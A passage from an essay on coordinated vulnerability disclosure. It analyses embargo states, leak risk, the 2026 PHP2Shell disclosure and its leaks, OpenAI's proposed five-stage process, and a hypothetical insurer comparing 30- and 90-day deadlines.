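- whether the vendor knows of the fault
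- whether a fix is ready
- whether users have installed it
- whether the public knows
- whether an exploit is public
- whether anyone has seen attacks

The state of a disclosure depends on six yes-or-no questions. The first three are whether the vendor knows about the fault, whether a fix is ready and whether users have installed it. Their answers can combine in only four ways, because each "yes" requires the one before it. The other three are whether the public knows, whether an exploit is public and whether attacks have begun. Their answers can combine in eight ways, which makes 32 possible states. The embargo makes sense only in the four states where the last three answers are all "no", so the participants should end it once any of them becomes "yes".

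Vultron also keeps the fault under embargo while the parties disagree about how long the embargo should last. If the finder proposes 90 days and the vendor's default is 30, a 30-day embargo starts at once, and the finder's 90 days become a proposal to extend it. New participants should accept the embargo before they see the report.

Each additional organisation that knows about the finding could leak it. If n organisations know and each has a chance q of leaking it before the release, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The values of q below are illustrative.

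| Organisations that know | Chance of a leak if q is 1% | Chance of a leak if q is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 45% | 84% |

The formula assumes that all organisations are equally careful and that they leak independently, and neither is true. A company that prepares public software packages can leak the fix by releasing a package too early, and a single careless message can reach a dozen others. A longer embargo also raises q for every organisation. But the table shows why telling 60 organisations is a different kind of decision from telling three, even if all of them are trustworthy.

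Each organisation told early should be able to act on the news. In the insurer's case, that means the library's maintainers and the two other vendors. A firewall company could do little, because the leak comes from two ordinary requests arriving at the same moment and there is no malicious request to block.

### The PHP disclosure

PHP is the best recent example of an embargo with many parties. The main account is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which pays several of the language's core developers.

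Two faults, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on many web servers without logging in. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. The security team worked on several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and nobody had a working attack, and the work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

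The reports of 2026 changed that:

- **30 July** Calif begins an audit of PHP under OpenAI's programme.
- **11 August** Calif reports a working attack that uses the fault from 2024. OpenAI independently reports the same root cause on the same day.
- **24 August** Wiz reports further ways to attack.
- **18 September** OpenAI reports more.
- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC** The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online.
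- **21 October** PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned.

The release came 71 days after Calif's report and 58 days after Wiz's. A 30-day deadline would have made the fault public on 10 September, and CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have done so on 25 September, unless the finders had agreed to wait.

The maintainers needed most of that time. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, interviewed an engineer who coordinated the work for the foundation. The developers had to find every place in the code where the same mistake could occur. Because they publish PHP as source code rather than finished programs, Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others also had to prepare packages. The team helped with fixes for old versions it no longer supports.

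PHP's security team knew first. Distributors of PHP received the patch early so that their users could update on release day. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the security team didn't know, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare wrote rules to block attacks. Governments also heard before the release. Only the rough order is clear, because nobody has published when each group was told.

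The bugs stayed secret for 70 days, then leaked by at least three routes within about a day. One leak came from a forum user who didn't know about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Another came from Calif, which mistakenly published a video of its attack. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that copies circulated after Calif deleted the video and sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. The foundation couldn't release the fixes immediately because distributors were still packaging them.

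The third was the distributor Chainguard, which released corrected packages early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits justified this. Barnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up.

Some evidence supports Lorenc. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the release, which would be three days before the CVE numbers leaked. If that attempt was real, somebody outside the group already knew. But an attempt doesn't establish that anyone had a working exploit. The foundation found no functional exploit among those it checked on the Tuesday evening,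 and several screenshots shared later showed attacks on specially altered copies of PHP.

Even if Lorenc was right about the danger, his remedy helped only Chainguard's customers. Under Vultron's rule, credible attacks end the embargo for everybody, so a participant who sees them should tell the maintainers and press for an immediate release or a public workaround. Broadcom's example shows that a distributor loses little by waiting. The company held its packages until PHP published, then released those for paying customers in less than an hour (Broadcom, 2026).

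Two days after the release, PHP published a follow-up advisory for a related but smaller problem. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical faults in November, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

The case supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. For about two years, the maintainers had only their own discovery to act on and no outside deadline, and they made slow progress. They finished within 71 days of seeing a working attack. The attack may have mattered more than any deadline, but this suggests that outside pressure works. But several full-time developers needed more than twice Anthropic's new 30-day period and still missed something. Thirty days seems too short for a fault this deep in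 a program this widely used, and Anthropic's exception for software that is hard to update should probably cover such cases.

### The five stages OpenAI drew from it

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* page set out how it had helped to coordinate the response and proposed a process for the next critical fault. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises the stages:

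1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the fault, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have strong AI models try to get round the fix and look for related faults.
2. Organisations that need preparation time get a head start. A distributor may adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company may write firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA, two White House bodies and partners abroad.
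4. Once the fix and the release plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people to install the fix.

Whether an organisation is told early depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information its task requires, which may be a few signs of attack to look for in its logs or a complete working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if attacks begin, the news leaks, a public code change reveals the fault, or the repair stalls.

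This order suits a fault of PHP's size, and waiting until stage four to tell the largest group gives most participants less time to leak. The government stage needs more care than the proposal gives it. Some governments use unfixed faults to break into other people's systems, so maintainers should ask which agency will receive the report and what it may do with it. OpenAI leaves several questions open, including how long the period should be and how to weigh early notice against leaks.

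Early disclosure may also be unfair. Saini warns in *Security and Vendor response* that corrected packages increasingly reach paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. The security of open-source software would then depend partly on who can afford a subscription. OpenAI's criteria would help if maintainers applied them strictly, because a volunteer distributor with millions of users protects more people than a company with a few hundred customers. But large companies find it easier to prove that they can keep a secret, so the third criterion may favour them anyway.

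### The insurer under a 90-day and a 30-day deadline

Day 0 is the Wednesday the insurer sends its written report. The vendor confirms the leak and traces it to the open-source library. In both versions, fully fixing the library takes 50 days.

| Day | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The insurer reports the fault | The same | Keeps the connector off; staff fetch files by hand |
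| 3 | The vendor reproduces the leak and stops customers sharing memory on its own servers | The same | Asks the vendor whether any of its own files leaked |
| 5 | The vendor tells the library's maintainers, who accept the embargo | The same | Has the testers send simultaneous requests from invented customers |
| 10 | The maintainers tell the two other vendors | The same | Reconnects the connector with narrower permissions and a check on every file |
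| 28 | The maintainers are still testing the complete fix | They release a version with sharing switched off, and a short advisory | Confirms that its vendor has the new version |
| 50 | They release the complete fix and the advisory | They release the complete fix as an ordinary update | Has the testers repeat their trials |
| 58 | | Full technical details | Checks what they reveal about its own set-up |
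| 80 | Full technical details | | The same check |

The insurer is in much the same position in both versions. Its vendor made the hosted service safe on day 3, so the insurer can use the connector again on day 10. It still limits the assistant's account to the claim a staff member has open. The assistant also checks that the policy number on each returned file matches the one on the claim before it shows anything. A mismatch blocks the file, switches the connector off and pages the incident lead.

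The shorter deadline benefits customers of the two other vendors, who can be safe 22 days earlier. At the illustrative 90% yearly chance of rediscovery used earlier, somebody else would have a 16% chance of finding the fault by day 28 and a 27% chance by day 50. The drawbacks are slower retrieval for three weeks and two updates instead of one.

That works because the maintainers could switch off the shared memory as a stopgap, long before they could make it safe. Without a stopgap, they would have to ask for an extension on about day 25, and the testers should grant it if the maintainers can show a patch under test. Otherwise, on day 30 the public would learn about a leak that some customers could stop only by giving up their connector.

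If the insurer's logs showed on day 12 that somebody was collecting files through one of the other connectors, the seven-day timetable would replace both of the others. By day 19, the maintainers would release whatever they had, with a warning that told customers how to switch off the sharing.

Schedule 3 could therefore set 30 days for a severe fault, counted from the first attempt to reach the vendor. It could allow extensions of up to 30 days at a time, to a limit of 90, if the vendor shows progress and protects its customers in the meantime. Full details would follow 30 days after the fix. Under clause 4 of the model contract, the testers delete their evidence that day, so anyone who wants to write about the case should agree beforehand on what to keep.
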